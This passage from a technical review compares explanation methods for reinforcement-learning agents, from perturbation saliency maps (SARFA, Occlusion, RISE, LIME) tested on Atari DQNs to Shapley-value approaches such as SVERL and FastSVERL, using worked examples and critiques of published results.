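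2 × 0.248 × (−0.360) / (0.248 − 0.360) ≈ 1.59

The numerator and denominator are both negative, so a feature that made the choice less attractive gets a positive score above the supposed maximum. If Δp were −K, the formula would divide by zero.

An implementation therefore needs a rule for negative Δp. Setting the score to zero would keep it in range but hide every feature that counted against the choice. Showing Δp with its sign would keep that information.

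### What removing one piece can miss

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA cannot show the importance of something absent, because it only removes things. In chess, an empty file (a column of squares with no pieces on it) can be the whole reason for a rook move, but it has no pieces to remove. They suggest adding pieces to empty squares as a possible solution.

They also note that scoring features one at a time does not account for how they depend on each other. If two knights guarded b6, the bishop's move would still work if either one were removed. Both knights could then score close to zero, even though the move would fail if both were removed.

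## Tests of whether a map shows value or choice

Beylier and colleagues point out that most researchers who draw saliency maps of agents look at a few maps from a single trained agent and interpret them by eye. This does not show whether the maps have *fidelity*, meaning that they match what the agent's computation depends on. Huber, Limmer and André measured fidelity for Q-learning agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, separately for the state value and the choice of action.

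They trained a DQN on each of four Atari games: Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They then compared five methods, all of which alter the screen and record how the Q-values change:

- Occlusion Sensitivity, which goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, covers one small patch at a time and scores it by how much the Q-value of the analysed action drops. This is the kind of score that gave the fuel 10 and the car 0 in the driving example.
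- Greydanus and colleagues' method blurs small regions and adds up the squared changes in all the Q-values.
- SARFA scores each region by how much it favours the chosen action over the others.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by how high the Q-value is when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain. Each patch's weight is its score.

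These methods have settings, such as the size of the patches, which people often adjust until the maps look reasonable. Huber, Limmer and André instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied screens. For each method, they kept the combination that did best on their own fidelity test among those that computed a map within three seconds. Occlusion and SARFA did best with the smallest black patches, but those maps took 11 or 12 seconds each, so the final comparison used slightly larger patches.

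### The insertion test

The test starts with a completely covered screen. Each step uncovers the map's 84 highest-ranked hidden pixels, about 1.2% of the screen, so the whole screen is visible after 84 steps. After each step, the agent processes the partly uncovered screen and the researchers record one of its outputs. They plot this output against the number of steps, and the area under the curve is the map's score for that screen. If the pixels that raise the output most are at the top of the map's ranking, the curve rises early and the area is large.

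Huber, Limmer and André preferred this to the opposite test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, because deletion is too similar to the way these methods make their maps.

They ran the test with two outputs. The first was the Q-value of the analysed action divided by its Q-value on the full screen, which measured how well a map finds features that matter for the state value. They needed the division because Q-values in Pac-Man ranged from about 1 on some screens to about 50 on others. The second output was the action's mean-baseline advantage, which measured how well a map finds features that matter for the choice.

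The driving agent shows why the two outputs favour different maps. Suppose that covering a feature sets it to 0, and that the agent's action is to move right:

| Uncovered so far | Q(right) | Advantage of right, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fuel only | 10.5 | 0 |
| Car only | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Fuel and car | 10.5 | 1.33 |

A map that ranks the fuel first does better on the Q-value, because the Q-value reaches 10.5 after one step instead of two, but a map that ranks the car first does better on the advantage.

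The Q-value is only a proxy for the state value. On the full screen, the analysed action is normally the greedy one, so the two are equal. On a partly covered screen, another action may have a higher Q-value, and the two then differ. For example, when the whole screen is covered, the driving agent's highest Q-value is 1, for staying in its lane, while Q(right) is 0.5. Recording the highest Q-value at every step would have tested the state value directly.

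### Scores for value and choice

The researchers used 1,000 screens from each game and included maps of random numbers for comparison. These are the average scores when black pixels covered the screen, with LIME represented by one of the three ways of dividing the screen that they tried:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Greydanus | SARFA | RISE | LIME (SLIC) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
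| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
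| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

In Pac-Man and Frostbite, Occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. Testing the maps only on the Q-value would have placed SARFA below RISE and LIME in both games, although it was the best of the five methods at finding pixels that matter for the choice. SARFA also had the highest advantage score in Space Invaders. The exception was Breakout, where LIME did best on both the Q-value and the advantage. Dividing the screen differently raised LIME's Q-value score in Breakout to 7.48.

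The scores vary widely from screen to screen. In Pac-Man, the standard deviation of the Q-value score was 3.2 for Occlusion and 1.8 for SARFA. In Breakout, LIME's average score was 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6. If the 1,000 screens were independent, the Pac-Man averages would still be clearly different, since the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.12. But the screens weren't independent, because they came from a stream of play in which neighbouring screens look alike, and there was only one agent per game. The averages also don't reliably show which method will do better on any one screen.

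Scores far above 1 look odd, because every Q-value curve ends at 1. If the area measures the curve's average height, as the random maps' scores of about 0.5 suggest, then Occlusion's score of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the average Q-value on partly uncovered screens was more than five times the Q-value on the real screen. One possible reason is that Occlusion ranks pixels by how much they raise the Q-value, so rewards are uncovered before dangers. For example, an agent could well expect more points from a Pac-Man screen with all the food and no ghosts than from the real one.

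The test therefore favours maps that distinguish features that raise the output from those that lower it. Greydanus and colleagues' formula squares the changes, so it highlights both kinds equally, which may explain some of its low scores.

### Whether the winners had an advantage

The method that did best on each test computes something similar to what the test measures. Occlusion scores a patch by its effect on one Q-value, and the Q-value test records that same Q-value. SARFA and the advantage both compare the chosen action with the others. SARFA discards any effect common to all actions, so it was unlikely to do best on the Q-value test.

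The results were not guaranteed, because the methods cover small patches of an otherwise complete screen, while most of the test uses screens with large parts missing. The network could respond quite differently to those screens. The benchmark shows that the difference between value and choice is large enough to change the ranking of methods on real games.

This result doesn't show that SARFA's particular formula is needed to explain a choice. A useful comparison would have been Occlusion applied to the mean-baseline advantage instead of the Q-value. If that had matched SARFA, most of SARFA's success would come simply from comparing actions, and its relevance term would add little. The researchers tried a similar method, Occlusion with a softmax over the Q-values, but only while choosing settings. At that stage they combined the Q-value and advantage scores into one number, so a setting that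 explained choice well but value poorly could have been rejected.

Huber, Limmer and André concluded that none of the methods can show in general which part of the screen mattered most for a decision; each can only show something narrower. The background in Pac-Man is black, so covering an object with a black patch effectively deletes it. With black patches, SARFA therefore shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and Occlusion shows which objects' presence affected the agent's evaluation of the state. The researchers advise deciding on the question first and then looking for a method and settings that suit it.

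In Pac-Man, the score display reflects the state value but isn't needed to pick a move. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted it, and they took this as a sign that SARFA explains choices. However, they did not change the displayed score to see whether the agent's choice of move depended on it.

### The colour of the covering

The rankings changed when random pixel values, rather than black, covered the screen. For the advantage, the random maps scored 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders, slightly higher than the best of the five methods in the main comparison, which scored 0.38 and 0.87. None of the five was clearly better than chance in these two games.

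The cause seems to be a mismatch in colour. The researchers had chosen black patches for both Occlusion and SARFA. When they switched Occlusion to grey patches and SARFA to blurring, the results for Pac-Man became:

| Map | Q-value, black covering | Advantage, black covering | Q-value, random covering | Advantage, random covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
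| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black patches | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurring | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Black patches work well when the test covers the screen in black, and grey patches or blurring work well when the test covers it with random values. Random pixel values average to mid-grey, which may be why grey patches work well in that version. With a suitable covering, Occlusion does better on the Q-value and SARFA does better on the advantage in both versions of the test. Both methods can do worse than a random map if the covering is unsuitable.

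The pattern with random covering was weaker in the other games. On the advantage, SARFA with blurring led Occlusion with grey patches by 0.73 to 0.66 in Frostbite and trailed it by 1.02 to 1.04 in Space Invaders. Both differences are negligible next to standard deviations above 1.

Huber, Limmer and André expected blurring to be less sensitive to the type of covering, since people use it partly to avoid choosing a colour, but it was just as sensitive. They regard this as a possible flaw in current methods. We should also expect this sensitivity in any removal score, because it compares the present screen with a particular alternative. A map made with black patches can accurately show what happens when objects vanish but be a poor guide to what happens when they turn into grey smudges.

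### Randomising the network's weights

A second check tests whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and draws a new map after each layer. If a map hardly changes when the weights that produce the Q-values are random, it can't be explaining those Q-values.

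Huber, Limmer and André ran this check on 1,000 screens per game and compared the maps using three similarity measures. Most methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, but this was probably because LIME always divides a given screen into the same patches, whatever the network's weights are.

Greydanus and colleagues' method was the clear exception, because randomising the output layer changed its maps much less than it changed Occlusion's. The researchers tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but replacing the sum over all actions with only the analysed action's Q-value made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

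The sum over actions explains this fairly well. A region that strongly affects the last hidden layer will change at least some of the Q-values whatever the output weights are, so squaring and summing the changes gives it a high score both before and after the randomisation. But the change in a single Q-value depends on one action's weights, and random weights can easily shrink it or reverse its sign.

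Puri and colleagues had already criticised the method for taking all actions into account, and Huber, Limmer and André describe their result as the first computational evidence for this criticism. But their modification makes the method map one Q-value, as Occlusion does, which doesn't explain the choice. Weight randomisation can show that a map is unrelated to the outputs, but a map of the state value and a map of the choice can both pass this test.

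### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Covering pixels produces screens that could never occur in the game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object.

They first surveyed how researchers use saliency maps of agents and collected 46 claims from 11 papers. In 40 of these claims, researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour as well as describing what it was looking at. Researchers ran further experiments for only three of the 46. The untested claims included Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their Enduro maps.

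Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using actor-critic agents. The first was that a Breakout agent aims the ball at tunnels in the wall of bricks. The maps seemed to support this because they strongly highlighted a tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore it. The highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it was not good evidence of a general strategy.

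The second explanation concerned the score display in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score about as strongly as the player's own character, and the experimenters suspected that the agent was using it to guide its route. They reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The score stayed about as bright in the maps as before, but the agent earned less, typically because it died early. The size of the loss differed between the four displays, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, at no more than 0.29 for any type of map.

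Under the rules of both games, the score doesn't affect which move is best, but the Amidar agent's moves depended on it anyway. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent can learn a fixed route and use the score to tell how far along it is. If the Pac-Man agent did something similar, the SARFA maps should have highlighted the score, but they left it dark.

Changing the displayed score could settle whether it affects a Q-learning agent's choice of action or only the state value. If the highest Q-value changed but the ranking of the actions stayed the same, the score would matter only for the state value. The new scores would have to be ones the agent had met in training, since a display counting down from 3,000 might change the ranking just by being unfamiliar.

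The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. Atrey and colleagues had noticed that nearby enemies seemed brighter in the maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness in object saliency maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.04. In maps made by blurring, nearby enemies were slightly brighter in the recorded frames, but moving the enemies had no consistent effect on those maps either.

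Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. Huber, Limmer and André point out that we can't tell from a failed explanation whether the map was unfaithful or the person misread it. For example, a map could correctly show that the network responds to a tunnel at one particular place on the screen, and the person could wrongly conclude that it responds to tunnels in general.

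### Maps in a study with players

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people understand Q-learning agents. They trained three DQN agents to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned the usual points, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one received a large penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

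Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and showed them short videos of the agents. Half of the groups saw moments picked at random, and the other half saw moments with a large action gap, where a mistake would lose a lot of reward by the agent's own estimate. Within each half, one group saw saliency maps laid over the video in green and one did not. An earlier version of the method for selecting large-gap moments used the difference between the best and worst Q-values. Huber and colleagues dropped it because two of the agents rarely took some of the nine actions, so the lowest Q-values could be almost arbitrary.

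Participants picked the better player from each pair of agents, chose the objects that mattered most to each agent, and described its strategy in words. The experimenters scored the last two tasks in points against answers they had written in advance:

| Task | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better agent, random moments | 54% | 65% |
| Picking the better agent, important moments | 70% | 71% |
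| Choosing the objects, random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Choosing the objects, important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Describing the strategy, important moments | 1.50 | 2.13 |

None of the improvements from adding maps was statistically significant, although those in picking the better agent from random moments (p = 0.062) and describing the strategy (p = 0.088) came close. However, among people who saw no maps, those shown the important moments did significantly better than those shown random moments, both at picking the better agent and at choosing the objects.

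The fall from 1.50 to 0.73 is harder to dismiss than the paper suggests. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps helped, which gave a p-value of 0.965. The same test for whether maps hurt would give about 0.035.

Part of the difficulty was reading the maps. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned what was important had highlights spread widely over the screen, and some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information. Participants mentioned the green highlights in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers.

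The maps were also poorly suited to explaining choices. Huber and colleagues made them with the version of relevance propagation that follows only the strongest contributions through the layers of image filters. When they randomised the network's weights, they found that the maps depended too little on its last two layers, which turn visual features into Q-values, so the maps looked much the same whichever action they were supposed to explain. The maps could show that an agent mostly responded to the area around Pac-Man, and participants who saw them mentioned this more often in their descriptions, but the maps could not show why the agent turned left instead of right.

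## Shapley values for values, contrasts and behaviour

Removing one piece at a time can give both knights that guard b6 a score near zero, because either one is enough to guard it. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Much of the research on feature attribution now builds on them (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026).

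To use Shapley values on an agent, we still have to choose an attribution target and decide what value it takes when some features are unknown.

### The Shapley formula

Let v(C) be the target when we know only the features in the set C. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i, or its *credit*, is

φ_i = sum over sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

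The last bracket is the change in the target when we reveal feature i after the features in C. The fraction before it is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The credit is therefore the average change that feature i makes when we reveal the features in a random order.

For the two knights, let v be 1 if the bishop's move works and 0 if it fails. Whichever knight we reveal first changes v from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing. Each knight comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

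Shapley proved that this is the only rule with certain properties, which Beechey and colleagues restate for reinforcement learning. The credits add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known. Two features that always make the same change get the same credit, and a feature that never makes a change gets none. The last property is *linearity*. For any two targets u and w and any two numbers α and β,

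φ_i(αu + βw) = α φ_i(u) + β φ_i(w)

This holds because the formula only multiplies the values of v by fixed weights and adds them up. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), it follows that

credit for Q(s,a) = credit for V(s) + credit for A(s,a)

We have to hide features in the same way for all three targets, so that the Q-value equals the state value plus the advantage for every set C.

For the driving agent, we can hide a feature by setting it to zero:

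| Features present | Q(right) | State value (highest Q) | Advantage, max baseline | Average Q | Advantage, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fuel only | 10.5 | 11 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Car only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.83 | 1.33 |
| Both | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 9.17 | 1.33 |
| **Credit of fuel** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Credit of car** | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | 1.33 |

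These credits equal the earlier removal scores, including the cancellation, because the car has the same effect with or without fuel. Shapley values help when features depend on each other, as the knights do, but they don't make the Q-value a better target for explaining a choice.

Linearity also applies to contrasts, so a feature's credit for Q(right) − Q(stay) is its credit for Q(right) minus its credit for Q(stay). This gives 0 − (−4) = 4 for the car and 10 − 10 = 0 for the fuel.

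### Hiding a feature by averaging

Zero is a sensible replacement here because it means "no car" or "no fuel", but in most games no single value means "unknown". Beechey and colleagues point out that a network will not necessarily treat a placeholder value as missing information if that value never appeared in training. The usual alternative is to average the target over many possible values of the hidden features.

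With averaging, the state value depends on whether we take the maximum before or after we average. Suppose there is a car ahead half the time, whether or not the agent has fuel. When the agent has fuel, the highest Q-value is 10.5 with a car ahead and 11 without one, so averaging these maxima gives 10.75. If we average first, the Q-values are 10 for moving left, 9 for staying and 10.5 for moving right, so the maximum is 10.5.

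The first number, 10.75, is the return we should predict if we can't see the road but know that the agent can. The second is the return the agent should expect if it has to choose a lane without looking. The difference of 0.25 is the agent's average gain from looking. The highest average can't exceed the average of the highest values, since an agent that sees more can always ignore the extra information.

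The car's credit for the state value is −0.25 with the first method and 0 with the second. Its credit for Q(right) is 0 with both, so its credit for the max-baseline advantage must be +0.25 with the first and 0 with the second. If the state value comes from one method and the advantage from the other, their credits don't sum to the credit for Q(right). The mean baseline avoids this problem because the order of averaging doesn't change the result.

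We must also choose which states to average over. *Marginal* averaging draws the hidden features from past play regardless of the known ones, which can create impossible states. *Conditional* averaging uses only past states that match the known features, but it can give credit to a feature that the target doesn't depend on.

Suppose that the driving agent has only ever been in two states, equally often: fuel with a car ahead, and no fuel with no car. The contrast between right and stay is 3.5 in the first state and −0.5 in the second, so it averages 1.5 when we know neither feature. The credits in the first state are then:

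| Averaging | Contrast, fuel known | Contrast, car known | Credit of fuel | Credit of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averaging, the fuel gets half of the credit for the lane change because we can infer the car's presence from the fuel's. Taking the difference between two actions' Q-values removes the fuel's direct effect on them, but we can still infer the car from the fuel. Marginal averaging is therefore better here for finding which inputs the agent's choice depends on, while conditional averaging is better for finding which inputs would let an observer predict the contrast.

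The choice of past states also determines what the credits explain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* warns that the definition of v substantially affects Shapley attributions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses this in supervised learning. It replaces hidden features with values from examples that the model labels differently, so the credits explain why this input got its label and those examples did not. For an agent, we could use states in which it takes a different action. Setting the car to zero does this on a small scale, since the agent stays in its lane without the car.

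### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target instead. Their *Counterfactual Shapley Values* attribute the contrast between the best action, a*, and another action a:

ΔQ(s,a*,a) = Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a)

They also define an average difference over all |A| actions:

(1/|A|) × sum over a of [ Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a) ] = Q(s,a*) − average of Q(s,a)

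The sum contains Q(s,a*) once per action, so dividing by |A| leaves a single Q(s,a*). The right-hand side is the mean-baseline advantage of the best action, so on the driving example, with absent features set to zero, the method gives the same scores as removal.

Shi and colleagues have a second version that compares the state values of the squares the two actions lead to. It leaves out the reward for the move itself, so it matches the contrast in Q-values only when both moves earn the same and there is no discounting. They used this version in GridWorld-1, a grid in which moving right is the best action on every square. The features are the agent's two coordinates, its row and its column. In state s₁, the top left corner, moving up or left bumps into a wall and leaves the agent where it is:

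| Target in state s₁ | Credit of row | Credit of column |
|---|---|---|
| Value after moving right | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Value after moving up or left | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Value after moving down | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Right minus up, or right minus left | 0 | 2.0 |
| Right minus down | −1.1 | 3.1 |
| Average difference, as published | −0.4 | 2.4 |

The row gets 3.2 for moving right and 3.2 for moving up, so it gets nothing for the contrast between them. All of the contrast goes to the column, the coordinate that moving right changes. Shi and colleagues found this more intuitive than the attributions of single values, which in some states gave more credit to the row.

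They report a similar result for a pendulum that the agent must swing upright by choosing one of 11 levels of torque. In the state they examined, the pendulum's speed received a large negative credit for the value of every action. They discounted this credit because it was about the same for every action, and concluded that the cosine of the pendulum's angle mattered most for the choice.

However, the credits in the grid are harder to interpret than they look. Moving up, left or down from s₁ is equally bad, but the credits for right over down differ from those for right over up and right over left, because moving down puts the agent in another row. The credits still add up to 2 in each case, so they are consistent, but a person who asks "why not up?" and "why not down?" gets different explanations for the same loss.

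A deeper problem is that the column gets a credit of 2 in GridWorld-1, even though the agent should move right whatever its row and column. Shi and colleagues set v to zero when no features are known, so the credits have to add up to the whole contrast. In their table, the contrast with the first alternative is about 2 on eight of the nine squares. If they had measured credit from the average contrast instead of from zero, there would have been almost no credit to divide between the two coordinates.

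The published averages also don't follow the formula. The formula divides by all four actions, including the best one, whose difference from itself is zero. The column's average would be (2 + 2 + 3.1 + 0) / 4 = 1.8. The table gives 2.4, which is the average over the three alternatives. Dividing by three instead of four makes every credit a third larger but doesn't change the order of the features. In a game with 18 actions, the difference would be 6%.

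The numbers for a taxi game are more puzzling. Shi and colleagues recommend using Q-values in games like this one, and the best action's Q-value can't be lower than another action's, so the credits for the contrast should add up to zero or more. But when the taxi should drop off its passenger, the credits for the best action over the fourth alternative are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, which add up to −5.9. Either the calculation differed from the definition or the numbers contain errors.

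Shi and colleagues hide features by retraining. For every set C, they train a new policy on only the features in C and take v(C) from that policy's values. Two features need four trainings, counting the empty set, and 16 features would need 65,536. In Minesweeper, where the agent has to open squares without hitting a mine, they treated all the known squares as one feature.

Retraining also changes what the credits describe. Beechey and colleagues object that a policy trained on fewer features solves a different problem, so it may not act as the original agent would without them. For example, an agent trained without seeing the road might learn to drive slowly. The difference between its values and the original agent's would then include the effect of driving slowly, which the original agent never learned to do.

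### Three games for one agent

Beechey and colleagues call their approach SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It keeps the original agent and hides features by conditional averaging, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. The 2025 version of SVERL has three separate games, each with its own v(C):

- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes action a, averaged over the states that match the known features.
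- **Outcome:** the return the agent actually gets from state s if it acts there with only the known features, using the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game, and acts normally everywhere else.
- **Prediction:** the state value, averaged over the states that match the known features.

Among policies that use only the known features, the averaged policy in the first two games has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original agent. It imitates the agent and is not optimised for reward.

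We can apply all three games to the driving agent in the state where both fuel and a car are present, assuming it meets the four combinations of fuel and car equally often. The agent moves right whenever there is a car ahead and stays otherwise. If it can't see whether there is a car, the averaged policy moves right half the time and stays the other half. Staying is worth 7 and moving right 10.5, so the policy's expected return is 8.75.

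| Game | Credit of fuel | Credit of car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of moving right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outcome: return the agent gets | 0 | 1.75 |
| Prediction: return we expect it to get | 5 | −0.25 |

The car gets positive credit for the outcome and negative credit for the prediction. A car ahead is slightly bad for the agent, so learning of it lowers our prediction. But since the car is there, the agent does much better if it can see the car. The fuel matters only for the prediction.

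In Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example, the first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at a second junction points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The two routes from the first junction are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip with −1.

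Suppose first that the car follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. At the first junction, seeing the direction raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a credit of 0.5 for the turn. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so the direction gets no credit for the return. At the second junction, turning at random gives an average return of 4, the midpoint between 9 and −1. Seeing the direction raises the return to 9, so the direction gets a credit of 5 for the return. The distance gets no credit in any of these cases.

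With SVERL's conditional averaging, the credits are different:

| Target | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The direction still gets credit for the first turn and none for the return, but it now shares that credit with the distance, because "10 miles" is enough to identify the first junction and so predict the turn. A car that never reads the distance gets the same explanation as one that reads both inputs.

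Beechey and colleagues accept this. They argue that a neural network usually makes some use of every input, and that marginal averaging could produce signs that don't exist, such as one pointing right at 2 miles. They also say that users need to understand the assumption to interpret the credits, which is demanding for someone who wants to know whether the car uses the distance.

### A position worth zero

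The tic-tac-toe position from the 2023 paper shows why the outcome and prediction games have to be separate. The agent must block a line that holds two of the opponent's marks, and any other move loses the game, with a penalty of 1 point.

Every square still gets zero credit for the prediction, because the agent only encounters positions worth 0. The state value is calculated as if the agent will block, so it does not reflect the point at stake.

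In the outcome game, hiding squares changes what the agent does. If the agent can't see the opponent's two marks, its averaged policy sometimes fails to block and loses, so the return falls below 0. Revealing the marks makes the agent more likely to block, and these two squares get the most credit.

A feature can also help the agent while lowering the predicted return. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code is AB or BA. This clue gets large positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, since the agent would do worse without it. But it gets large negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code, BB.

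The behaviour and outcome games can also assign credit differently. In one square of a small grid in the 2023 paper, the x-coordinate gets more credit than the y-coordinate for the probability of the best move, but both get the same credit for the return because knowing only x also makes the worst move more likely. Two features that raise the probability of the best move equally may also prevent different mistakes.

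Plausible explanations of these credits need checking. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that a taxi's y-coordinate contributed more than its x-coordinate to its return because knowing y kept the agent from trying to pick up passengers in the wrong place. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

Averaging the credits over many states doesn't give a ranking of the features. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's average credit, for both behaviour and prediction, is zero over the states the agent visits. The credits measure departures from an average over those same states, so the positive and negative ones cancel. The outcome game doesn't have this problem, but the researchers say it is unclear what its average would mean.

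### Comparing actions with the behaviour game

Shi and colleagues object that SVERL explains how features contribute to the agent's return, not why the agent chose one action over another. This fairly describes the outcome game, the main proposal of the 2023 paper. But that paper also applied Shapley values to action probabilities, an approach that became the behaviour game in 2025.

The behaviour game explains why the agent is more likely to take an action here than it is on average. It can also compare two actions because Shapley values are linear, so the credit for π(a|s) − π(b|s) is the credit for the first probability minus the credit for the second. Rachum and colleagues list this difference among their measures of behaviour and suggest using such measures in SVERL instead of the return, but they did not implement this suggestion.

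A feature's credit for a difference in probability between two actions can differ from its credit for the difference in their Q-values. If we set absent features to zero, removing the car changes the probability of moving right from 1 to 0 and leaves the probability of moving left at 0, so the car gets a credit of 1 for right over left. Its credit for the difference in Q-values is 0, because the car doesn't affect either Q-value. The behaviour game gives it credit because, without the car, staying would have a higher Q-value than either move.

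The behaviour game also can't show how close the decision was. A greedy agent moves right with probability 1 whether right is better than the alternatives by 0.01 or by 10. Attributing the contrast in Q-values shows how much of that lead each feature accounts for, which addresses the part of Shi and colleagues' objection that the behaviour game doesn't. The two methods work best together, because the behaviour game shows which features changed the action.

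### FastSVERL

The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because it needs v(C) for all 2ⁿ sets of features and each v(C) is an average over many states. Beechey and colleagues put the limit at about the size of their Minesweeper game, which has 16 features and 175,000 states. With 36 features, there are almost 69 billion sets.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* describes FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the credits. For the behaviour game, it uses two networks.

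The first network estimates v(C). It takes a state in which a placeholder value replaces the features outside C, and it is trained to predict the agent's action probability in the full state. Many different states become identical after this replacement, so the network can't predict each probability exactly. Its squared error is smallest when it outputs the average probability across those states, which is the v(C) that SVERL needs. The placeholder works here because this network, unlike the agent's, is trained on inputs that contain it.

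The second network outputs a credit for every feature at once. Training picks a state, an action and a random set C, and reduces the squared error

[ v(C) − v(none) − sum of the credits of the features in C ]²

Training samples very small and very large feature sets more often than medium-sized ones. If the sampling frequencies are right and the features' credits add up to v(all) − v(none), the credits that minimise the average error are exactly the Shapley values. The network's outputs may not add up to this total, so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features.

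The prediction game works the same way, with the state value in place of the probability. The outcome game needs another network to estimate the return for each combination of a state to explain and a set of known features.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the outcome game on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the true answers. The mean squared errors of all three networks fell below 0.01, though errors in the earlier networks carried over to the later ones. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in a credit, and some credits in the road-sign example were only 0.25. This accuracy is good enough to find the most important features but not to rank the minor ones.

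They then trained FastSVERL on much larger versions:

| Features | States, at least | Updates, first network (behaviour) | Updates, second network (behaviour) | Final training error, outcome credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.63 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.76 |

The number of updates hardly changed as the game grew, which is impressive given that the number of possible sets rose 4,096-fold. But nobody can calculate the true credits for games of this size, and a low training error shows only that the credits fit the estimates of v(C), which could be wrong. The training error for the outcome game also rose almost fivefold from the smallest of these games to the largest. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time, so the number of updates is the only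 measure of how much computation was needed.

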